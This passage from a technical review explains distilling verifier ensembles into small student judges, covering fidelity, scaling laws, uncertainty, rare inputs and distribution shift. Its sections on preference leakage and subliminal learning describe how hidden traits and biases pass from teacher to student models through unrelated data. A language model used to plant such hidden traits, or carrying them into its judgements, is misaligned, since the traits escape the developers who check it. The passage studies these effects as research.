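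A network that has learned one such feature already gets most of its training data right. According to the summary of the argument in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), it then memorises the rest, perhaps the last 10%, without learning more features. Networks trained from different random seeds learn different features, so the ensemble has more features than any single member. A single network could hold all these features, but training on hard labels stops before it learns them. Training on the ensemble's soft labels makes the student learn more of them. If a picture of a cat contains something that looks like part of a car, the ensemble might output 90% cat and 10% car, and the student has to learn the car feature to match the 10%.

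Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for data with this structure and a two-layer network, a student can match the ensemble's error bound, which is about a fiftieth of a single network's error. They also showed that self-distillation, where the teacher is one network of the same design as the student, roughly halves the error.

Their experiments with real networks showed smaller gains. These are the accuracies for four designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with ensembles of ten:

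| Network | Single | Self-distilled | Distilled from ensemble | Ensemble | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 76.9% | 40% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 81.1% | 56% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 84.7% | 72% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 84% |

The wider networks, whose names end in 10, kept more of the gain. For every design, self-distillation scored within a point of ensemble distillation, so the students would have made most of their improvement without an ensemble. A developer can measure what an ensemble adds by also distilling a single good teacher and comparing the two students.

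It's unclear how much of this account applies to verifiers. A yes-or-no verifier outputs only one probability, which can carry less information about extra features than a distribution over 100 classes.

### A guarantee for a distilled majority vote

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, proved a result about distilling ensembles that needs no assumption about features. It concerns generators, which write out solutions, and not verifiers. They train several generators on random resamples of $n$ worked solutions and combine them by majority vote on each token. The ensemble then solves $n_u$ new, unlabelled prompts, and a single student learns to reproduce its solutions. If the ensemble makes an error on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts, the student's error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

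$$5\varepsilon + \frac{9}{n_u}\left(d_G\log(2n_uT+1) + \log\frac{8}{\delta}\right)$$

$T$ is the length of a solution in tokens, and $d_G$ measures how flexible the class of generators is. The second term shrinks as the number of unlabelled prompts grows, and $n\log(nT)$ prompts are enough for the student's error to shrink at the same rate as the ensemble's. With $n = 1{,}000$ worked solutions of $T = 1{,}000$ tokens each, this is about 14,000 prompts.

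The bound allows the student's error rate to be five times the ensemble's, plus the second term, so if the ensemble errs on 2% of prompts, the student could err on 10% plus that term. The bound also depends on strong assumptions. Some generator in the student's class must be perfect, the new prompts must come from the same distribution as the old ones, and training must find the student that best fits the ensemble's solutions. With one-token solutions, the setting reduces to ordinary classification, including yes-or-no verdicts, but the same assumptions must still hold.

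### Enough capacity, but low fidelity

Training often fails to find the student that best matches its teacher. Stanton and colleagues showed this in 2021 by distilling an image classifier into a student with the same architecture. The student could have matched its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights, but it agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes.

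They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the mixture, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. At 25% or less, it settled on a different and worse solution. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

Increasing the student's size had very little effect on fidelity when the teacher was an ensemble of five networks. Stanton and colleagues also tried many ways of varying the training images, and the best reached 86% agreement between student and teacher on test images. Adding synthetic images helped the student agree with its teacher on new inputs, but made the training labels harder to match.

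Whether low fidelity is a problem depends on how good the teacher is. When the teacher was a single network with the same architecture as the student, students that matched it more closely were less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, students that matched it more closely were slightly more accurate, because the ensemble was right more often when it disagreed with a student. Among students of ensembles, the highest-fidelity student was always the best calibrated, even when it was not the most accurate.

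The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to verifiers. Matching a teacher is easier with two possible verdicts than with 100 classes, and a small student agreed with its teacher on handwritten digits more than 99% of the time.

### Student size, data and teacher quality

For language models, researchers can predict fairly precisely how good a student will be. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distilled models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens. They measured cross-entropy loss on held-out text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

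$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and the teacher. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss that the same student would reach by training on ordinary text without a teacher, and the other letters are positive constants. The formula fits the results to within about 1%.

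The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more data, with diminishing returns, and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The formula leaves out the teacher's size because it affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the second term, because the student finds the teacher harder to imitate. If a new teacher lowers $L_T$ by 0.2 and raises the second term by 0.3, the student ends up 0.1 worse. This is called the capacity gap, so the strongest teacher isn't always the best choice for a small student, though larger students can make use of better teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* also reports that students do worse when the gap is too large, across several distillation methods.

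The second term is always positive, so the formula always predicts that a student will be worse than its teacher, but Busbridge and colleagues saw some students beat their teachers.

They also found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or compute, which grows with the size of the student. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for image classifiers. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student trained on the true labels was right 35.4% of the time, and one trained on a teacher's soft labels 60.8%. With all the images, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%. On a set of 75,750 food photographs, the student scored 81.8% with true labels and 75.1% with distillation, while the teacher itself scored only 70.8%. Developers of verifiers usually have few gold labels and plenty of unlabelled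 answers, which favours distillation. If they have tens of thousands of gold labels and a mediocre teacher, training on the gold labels directly is worth trying.

Busbridge's formula predicts a student's next-token loss, which does not show how accurate the student will be as a verifier. The formula also applies to students trained from scratch, whereas most verifier students start from a pretrained model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the formula assumes a fixed set of training text. A judge that learns from its own text changes its training data as it improves. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits separate laws for that case, using the teacher's size, its performance or both. Weaver's student improved with more training data, but the team tested only one student size, which is not enough to fit such a law.

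### Checks that a small model cannot do alone

Some verdicts depend on a calculation or a fact that a small model cannot supply. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked two Llama models to check calculations with three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the calculations involved more numbers, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed steady. When the smaller model could write and run code, most of the drop disappeared.

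Kang and colleagues trained verifiers with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on the verdicts of larger ones, but the students still missed numerical errors. A student that cannot multiply 8 by 12 cannot tell whether the answer is 96 or 86, even if its teacher labelled every training example correctly.

T1 gives the small verifier a tool and selects an answer in two stages:

1. The model writes code that redoes the solution's calculations, runs it, and rejects the solution if the results don't match. For factual questions, it looks up documents instead.
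2. A distilled reward model or judge scores the solutions that are left.

The model also learns from a larger teacher how to use the tool. The simplest version picks the solution with the highest $f \times r$, where $f$ is 1 if the solution passes the tool check and 0 if it fails, and $r$ is the verifier's score.

Kang and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument about memory. Suppose a verifier must check whether $a + b = c$, where $a$ and $b$ can each take $M$ values. There are about $2M^3$ such statements, and the researchers argue that a nearly perfect verifier without a tool must store an amount of information that grows with $M^3$. A verifier with a calculator needs to store none. The argument holds only if the model has to learn each sum as a separate fact. A model that had learned the procedure for addition would need far less memory, so the argument fits factual knowledge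 better than arithmetic.

The experimental results are stronger. On MATH500, with 64 solutions per problem, a 1B judge with the tool check did better than an 8B judge without it. Both judges were distilled and write out their reasoning. The judge generated about 4,400 tokens per solution and the tool check added another 600, increasing the tokens used for verification by 14%. For a student that outputs a score in a single pass, 600 extra tokens would be a far larger percentage increase.

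The tool made results worse on geometry problems and on the hardest level of MATH500. It can also wrongly reject a correct solution, which the second stage cannot recover. The tool does not catch errors of understanding either. Answer C to the cookie problem treats a dozen as 10 instead of 12. Code that follows its steps would confirm that 8 × 10 = 80 and 80 ÷ 16 = 5, so the reward model still has to detect the mistake.

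## What does the student lose that an accuracy score does not show?

Suppose five verifiers each estimate the probability that an answer is correct. All five give the first answer 0.7. Three of them give the second answer 1, one gives it 0.4 and one gives it 0.1. The average is 0.7 both times, so a student trained on averages gets the same label for both answers. It could match every average exactly and still be unable to tell which answer the verifiers disagreed on.

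An accuracy test only compares verdicts with gold labels. It can miss the loss of the teacher's reasoning, a drop in accuracy on rare inputs, and biases that the student picks up from its teacher.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, is in the labels themselves. If people split 70 to 30 over which of two summaries is better, even a perfect reward model should give the more popular one a probability of 0.7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it.

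An ensemble makes it possible to estimate both. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that output an uncertainty along with each score, gives the standard way to split the variance. For $M$ verifiers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it becomes

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{lack of knowledge}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{uncertainty in the labels}}$$

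The first term on the right is large when the verifiers disagree with each other, and the second is large when each verifier is unsure. For the two answers above, the results are:

| | Five scores | Average | Total | Lack of knowledge | Uncertainty in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Second answer | 1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.066 |

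When a student distilled from an ensemble outputs 0.7, that number reflects the ensemble's total uncertainty but doesn't show how much comes from noise in the data and how much from uncertainty about the model. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020) write in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* that standard distillation erases this division.

The split matters because the two answers need different handling. A gold label for the second answer would show which verifiers were wrong and could be used to train them. If people disagree about the first answer, one more label would add little. Strong disagreement is also a reason to pass an answer to a stronger model or a person.

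The formula can mislead, though. If five verifiers all give the step 8 × 12 = 96 a score of 0.7, their uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, because the arithmetic has a definite answer. The formula still counts it as uncertainty in the labels, because it measures lack of knowledge by how much the verifiers' scores differ. It also finds no lack of knowledge when all the verifiers are confidently wrong, as Kohli's nine judges were on 29 items.

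### How a student can keep the disagreement

A student can keep the disagreement if it outputs more than one number. There are three main options:

| Student's output | Output for the disputed answer | What it still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.7 | All of the disagreement |
| Mean and variance | 0.7 and 0.144 | Which verifiers objected, and how the scores cluster |
| Parameters of a distribution | 0.32 and 0.14 | Which verifiers objected, and any pattern the distribution cannot represent |
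| One score per verifier | 1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.1 | Nothing, if the student matches every verifier |

All three need each verifier's scores, so the developer has to save them during labelling. A developer who keeps only the combined label would have to run the whole ensemble again to recover the disagreement.

**Mean and variance.** The student outputs a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ for each answer, and minimises

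$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i\left[\frac{(p_i-m)^2}{2v}+\frac{1}{2}\log v\right]$$

This loss is lowest when $m$ is the average of the verifiers' scores and $v$ is their variance. The first term penalizes a small $v$ when the verifiers disagree, and the second penalizes a large $v$ when they agree. In practice $v$ needs a lower limit, because identical scores would push it to zero.

*RewardUQ* notes that earlier reward models that output a score and a variance learned from preference data, so their variance represents noise in the labels. A student that learns from the separate scores of an ensemble of verifiers has the same two outputs, but its variance represents disagreement between the verifiers.

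**A whole distribution.** Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, introduced a student that predicts how the ensemble's outputs are distributed. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which for a yes-or-no verdict reduces to a Beta distribution with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The student chooses them to make the verifiers' actual scores as probable as possible:

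$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \log \text{Beta}(p_i;\, a, b)$$

The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the spread grows as $a+b$ shrinks. With $a = 70$ and $b = 30$, nearly all of the distribution lies close to 0.7, as it should for the first answer. With $a = 0.32$ and $b = 0.14$, the mean is still 0.7, but most of the distribution is near 0 or 1.

Malinin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with ensembles of 100 networks. They measured each model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and how well its uncertainty separated CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar photographs of scenes. The last column gives the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

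| Model | Classification error | Detecting unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble | 26.3% | 88.4% |
| Student of the average | 28.0% | 73.8% |
| Student of the distribution | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| Student of the distribution, with extra images | 28.0% | 86.5% |

The two kinds of student were equally accurate, and more accurate than a single network. But the student trained on the average was slightly worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images. This also happened with CIFAR-10, but not with a third dataset.

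The extra images came from another dataset and needed no labels. They help because an ensemble's members mostly agree on the data they trained on, which leaves the student few examples of disagreement to learn from. The extra images also raised the student trained on the ensemble's average to 80.6%. For a verifier, this suggests collecting the ensemble's scores on answers its members did not train on, including some unusual ones.

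Distribution distillation gave good results only when the team raised the temperature early in training and then lowered it gradually. On unfamiliar images, the student was more uncertain than the ensemble, probably because a Dirichlet distribution cannot represent every pattern of disagreement. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) found that training converges poorly at larger scale and proposed several fixes. A yes-or-no verifier has only two classes, so it may avoid some of these problems.

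**One score per verifier.** A student can also have several output layers, or heads, on one shared network, each trained to predict one verifier's scores. The developer could then calculate the mean, minimum or variance of those scores, and could change the rule for combining them without retraining the student.

Adding heads to a reward model takes little extra memory or compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten linear heads on a reward model with 2 billion parameters. The ten heads together have only 20,480 trainable parameters, and a single pass produces all ten scores. The model takes up 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models. The heads were trained on the same preference data but still gave different scores to the same answers.

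These heads did not learn from ten different teachers, so their disagreement is not the same as an ensemble's. All ten heads will miss anything the shared network does not detect. Distilling a different verifier into each head would give their disagreement a better basis, but the student would still need enough capacity to represent what each verifier responds to. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) recommends distilling an ensemble into a set of students, because one small network trained on the average captures the ensemble's uncertainty poorly.

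### Which uncertainty estimates work best?

A student that outputs an uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty is higher when the student is more likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tested this for four kinds of reward model:

- An ensemble of 20 small heads on a fixed language model.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that are added to its weights.
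- A single model run 20 times with different parts of its last layer switched off at random.
- A single linear head, with a formula that estimates how uncertain its weights are.

The study compares designs that a student could use, but it does not measure how well a student keeps a teacher's uncertainty, because its models learned from preference data.

Each model gives an answer a score and a range around it. When it compares two answers, *RewardUQ* counts the prediction as confident if their ranges do not overlap. The study then rewards confident predictions that are right and penalises confident ones that are wrong. If $w$ is the share of all predictions that are right, $C_r$ the share that are confident and right, and $C_w$ the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

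$$\frac{C_r}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{C_w}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

Two reward models that are both right on 80 of 100 pairs have the same accuracy, but their confidence can still set them apart. If the first is confident about all 100, it scores 0.40. If the second is confident about 50 of its right predictions and only 5 of its wrong ones, it scores 0.46.

The single linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better on one training dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods keep the language model fixed, and both did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than the other two methods, which adapt more of the model. Larger models brought diminishing returns because they were more often confident when wrong.

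A developer adding an uncertainty output to a student should therefore probably start from an existing reward model and compare a few methods on gold labels. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its ranking of the methods may not match how useful they are in reinforcement learning.

### Turning disagreement into a more cautious score

Once a developer has the disagreement, the usual way to use it is to lower the scores of disputed answers. The minimum and the penalised mean, which Coste and colleagues tested, both do this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules and the plain mean are all related to one formula:

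$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the result is. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. In between, low scores count for more than high ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula exactly equals the penalised mean with a penalty of $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

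For the first answer, the formula gives 0.7 whatever $\beta$ is. For the disputed answer, it gives:

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.74 |

The penalised mean is 0.05, half the lowest score that any verifier gave (0.1). Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a low value. They still recommend the penalised mean as a default for small ensembles, since the finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance. A student that predicts variance is therefore learning from noisy targets, although it can average out some of the noise across similar answers.

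The argument is theoretical and assumes that the disagreement predicts error well. If it does, a developer could also apply the formula before distillation and use the result as the pseudo-label. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the student would learn to output 0.7 for the first answer and 0.38 for the second. The student would need only one output, but the developer could not change the level of caution later without retraining it. That output would also no longer be the probability that an answer is correct.

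Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, skip the student verifier and distil reward models directly into a policy. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ minimises

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) - c\,\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

$\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more training has favoured $y_1$ over $y_2$, and the loss makes this match the difference between their rewards. The idea is the same as in *RM-Distiller*'s score-difference loss, except that the student here generates answers instead of scoring them.

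Fisch and colleagues use a family of reward models to allow for uncertainty about which one is right. Each reward model has its own ideal policy, and the cautious method searches for the ideal policy closest to the original one. The family needs careful selection because it may not contain a good reward model if it is too small. If it is too varied, almost any change to the policy will score badly under at least one member, and the policy will hardly improve.

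They tested this on summarisation with a family of five reward models. The longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the models' respective training pairs, so the models differed in how much they favoured length. When the preference data was biased towards or against length, distillation and its cautious versions gave better policies than two standard methods that train directly on preferences. With unbiased data, the results were similar. Another reward model, not people, judged quality.

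### How much is the disagreement worth?

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges that scored its answers using written criteria, then tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The policy scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 0.338 with DeepSeek V3.1. Training with the average of the two judges gave 0.307, worse than DeepSeek alone.

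The team then excluded from the policy's training the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, and the score rose to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, they also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, and reached 0.364. The best single judge reached 0.339.

A student trained on the average could not have supported this method, because it would have given disputed answers ordinary middling scores. The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a smaller set of HealthBench questions, the policy scored 0.314 with no exclusions, 0.273 when the team excluded 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. There is no obvious reason why excluding 2% would hurt and 5% would help, so some of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. On graduate-level science questions, where the team repeated the training five times, the improvement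 over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues warn that excluding disputed answers could also discard cases where one judge correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed.

### A score gives no argument to inspect

A teacher that writes out its reasoning might reject answer C to the cookie problem because a dozen is 12, not 10. A person can check that reason in a few seconds. A student that has learned only the verdict outputs just a score, such as 0.2, so anyone who doubts it has to work through the problem again.

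A student that outputs only a score is also harder to debug. If a judge writes that it rejected a correct solution for skipping a step, a developer can change its instructions. A low score alone could be due to the missing step, the formatting, or an unusual word. VeriFine's separate scores for each criterion recover some of this information, but they don't show which part of the answer lowered the score.

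Asking the teacher for an explanation afterwards only partly solves the problem, because the student may have reached the same verdict for a different reason, such as the answer's length. If the two verdicts differ, the teacher's explanation may show that the student was wrong, but not why. Even a judge's own explanation can leave out what influenced its verdict, so reading it catches visible errors better than hidden biases.

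Outputting only a score could also make the student less accurate on problems that need several steps. A judge that writes out its reasoning can calculate one result and use it in the next step. A student that scores in one pass has to do every step within a fixed number of layers. This should matter less when the answer already shows its steps, because the student can check each one against the text before it. But if an answer to the cookie problem says only "5", the student has to solve the whole problem in that one pass.

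The evidence is mixed on whether small models are worse at checking long calculations. The smaller of the two models that Kang and colleagues tested struggled with longer ones. But Weaver's student kept about as much of its teacher's gain on MATH500 as on two benchmarks of general knowledge, and *RM-Distiller*'s student beat GPT-4o on RewardBench's reasoning questions. These student results don't separate problems by number of steps, so accuracy could fall sharply on the longest problems without the average showing it. A developer can check by grouping gold-labelled problems by solution length and comparing the student with its teacher in each group.

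### Rare inputs

An average can also hide large losses on uncommon inputs. Suppose 1% of answers contain a certain kind of error, and the teacher judges 90% of those answers correctly but the student only 50%. If the two are equally accurate on everything else, the student's overall accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points lower. A random test set of 1,000 answers would include about ten of these cases, too few to measure the drop well.

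Training makes such failures likely because it usually minimizes the average loss over all examples. A small student that cannot learn everything will lower that average most by getting the common cases right. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found this kind of damage in image classifiers compressed by pruning, which removes many of a network's weights. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the compressed networks did disproportionately worse on a small set of images, many of them unusual or noisy.

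Evidence from pruned image classifiers may not carry over to distilled verifiers, but newer results for student models are consistent with the same problem. One of the safety classifiers that Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled became much worse at recognising self-harm, a rare category, when they stopped giving rare categories extra weight. *RM-Distiller*'s student was close to GPT-4o on RewardBench overall but far behind on the difficult chat questions, though those are not necessarily rare.

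With an ensemble, some information is lost when the scores are averaged, before the student sees any data. If 32 verifiers give a wrong answer 0.9 and one verifier detects an unusual error and gives it 0.05, the average is 0.87. The student's label is then almost the same as the 0.9 it would have been if no verifier had detected the error. Better weights help if that one verifier is accurate in general, but not if it is a specialist that is usually no better than the others. Giving the student a separate output head for each verifier would preserve the low score.

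A developer has to look for rare cases deliberately to find these losses. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 examples. If a category makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample would need about 25,000 gold-labeled examples to include 250 from that category.

### Favouring related models

Distillation can also add an unwanted bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge tends to favour a model trained on synthetic data if the judge is related to the model that generated the data. The judge and the generator count as related if they are the same model, if one is derived from the other, or if both belong to the same family. The bias appeared across several models and benchmarks, and was harder to detect than previously known biases in judges.

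For example, a developer might train a chatbot on GPT-4o's answers and then use GPT-4o to compare it with a rival. The chatbot may win partly because its answers resemble GPT-4o's own. If the developer distils GPT-4o's verdicts into a small judge, the training labels will contain the same bias, and the small judge could learn it.

*Preference Leakage* did not test this for distilled judges, but it's plausible because the bias is in the labels, so a student can learn it without sharing a base model with its teacher. A student that matches its teacher more closely would be more likely to learn the bias. Testing the student against the same teacher would not reveal the bias, since both would favour the same answers.

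A judge from a different model family than the one used in training gives a better check. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train some of their policies and to grade them on HealthBench, so they regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash. The ranking of the policies was similar, and their best method still came first.

### Subliminal learning

A more surprising kind of transfer happens when the training data seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Researchers first reported this in 2025 and called it **subliminal learning**. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

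1. A developer instructs a teacher model to love cats, for example, and asks it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. A student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat" much more often than before.

This effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to match those numbers, the weight changes also affect how it talks about animals. Training a different model on the same numbers would not have this side effect.

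Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the size of the LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training can also transfer traits related to the teacher's, so testing for one trait may not capture the whole effect.

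Judges can pass on traits too. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a biased judge's choices between answers unrelated to its bias could shift the preferences of a policy built on the same base model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that scores alone can transfer traits in some settings, but detected no transfer from judges in a different model family.

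None of these experiments distilled a large judge or ensemble into a small scoring model, so they do not show subliminal learning in distilled judges. It is also less likely in the usual setup, because a student with fewer parameters than its teacher cannot start from the same weights unless the developer makes it by removing parts of the teacher or the teacher's base model. Weaver's student, for example, starts from ModernBERT and learns from 33 other models. Sharing starting weights is easier when the student and teacher are the same size, or when a developer builds a judge and the policy it trains from the same open-weight model.

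For most distilled judges, biases visible in the teacher's verdicts are a more immediate concern. If a teacher prefers long answers, its verdicts show that preference, and a student built on any base model can learn it, as *RM-Distiller*'s preference-only baseline did.

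## How reliable is the student on inputs unlike its training data?

A student's error on any set of inputs can't exceed its teacher's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong as well, or the teacher is right and the student disagrees with it. If $S$ and $T$ are the verdicts of the student and the teacher, and $Y$ is the correct verdict, then

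$$\underbrace{P(S \ne Y)}_{\text{student's error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{P(T \ne Y)}_{\text{teacher's error}} \;+\; \underbrace{P(S \ne T)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Both terms on the right can grow when the inputs change. A developer can measure the disagreement by running the teacher on a sample of the new inputs, but measuring the teacher's error requires gold labels.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of the old answers and the student disagrees with it on 5%. The table shows two ways the student could get worse on new answers. The student's error rate also can't be lower than the difference between the teacher's error rate and the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher.

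| | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 10% | 5% | 5–15% |
| New answers that are harder only for the student | 10% | 20% | 10–30% |
| New answers that are harder for both | 25% | 5% | 20–30% |

In the last row, the student is wrong at least a fifth of the time but agrees with its teacher exactly as often as before.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What a comparison with the teacher shows |
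|---|---|---|
| The questions | University geometry replaces school arithmetic | The student's new mistakes, but not those it shares with the teacher |
| The models that answer | A newer model writes longer solutions with subtler errors | The same |
| The share of correct answers | A fifth of answers are correct, down from half | Nothing, if the teacher still assumes a half |
| The standard | A right number reached by wrong reasoning no longer passes | Nothing, unless the teacher gets new instructions |

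A change in the inputs is called covariate shift, and a change in which labels are right is called concept drift. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) use these standard terms in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, and add that the labellers can also change, as when a person gets tired. An ensemble has a similar problem if a company updates one of the commercial models in it without changing the model's name.

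Developers replace the models whose answers the student scores every few months, and these new models are probably the most common source of shift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* notes that the answers also change gradually when developers train a policy against the student.

When a smaller share of answers is correct, the student's acceptances become less reliable, even if it is as good as ever at telling right from wrong. Take a student that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If half of all answers are correct, then 80% of the answers it accepts are correct. If only 5% are correct, that figure drops to 17%, although the student still gives the right verdict 80% of the time. A developer who used it to filter training data would then keep mostly wrong solutions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that even Weaver, a full ensemble, has trouble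 picking a correct answer on AIMO 2024, a particularly difficult benchmark, because so few of the answers are correct.

### Why pseudo-labels go stale

Weaver estimates the share of correct answers and the verifiers' accuracies from the data it is labelling. A developer can repeat both estimates whenever the data changes. The student can't re-estimate either quantity, because it learned only the labels produced from the original estimates.

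Take the share of correct answers. In the earlier example with three verifiers, the votes yes, yes, no meant a probability of 0.86 when half of all answers were correct, and 0.61 when a fifth were. A student that learned from the first set of labels will go on giving such answers about 0.86 after a move to harder questions. If the share of correct answers changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a developer can correct the student's probability $p$ without retraining:

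$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A probability of 0.86 means odds of about 6.2 to 1. The odds that a random answer is correct have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so dividing by 4 gives corrected odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.61. This correction matters for filters with a fixed threshold, but not for best-of-N selection.

The correction works only if the verifiers still accept the same share of correct answers and the same share of incorrect ones, which may not hold on harder questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored this by grouping questions by difficulty and fitting Weaver separately to each group.

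Changes in the verifiers' accuracies can distort the labels more. Suppose three verifiers are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of all answers are correct. If the first two accept an answer and the third rejects it, the answer has a 98% chance of being correct. Now suppose a new model writes answers that the first verifier judges correctly only 60% of the time and the third 90%. With the same votes, an answer now has only a 60% chance of being correct, but a student that learned from the old labels would still output something close to 98%.

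To keep such estimates current, a developer has to decide how much old data to use. Mazzetto and colleagues proved a bound that shows the trade-off. Let $C$ be the table of current correlations between the votes of each pair of labellers, and $\hat C$ an estimate of it from the latest $r$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no entry in the table is wrong by more than

$$\underbrace{\left(\frac{2}{r}\,\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}}_{\text{random error}} \;+\; \underbrace{12\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{r-1})}_{\text{error from drift}}$$

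Here $n$ is the number of labellers, and $d_1$ is the largest change in any labeller's accuracy between the latest example and the one before it. Similarly, $d_2$ is the largest change one step earlier, and so on. The first term shrinks as $r$ grows, because more examples reduce random error. The second term is a sum of past changes, so it grows as the data includes older examples.

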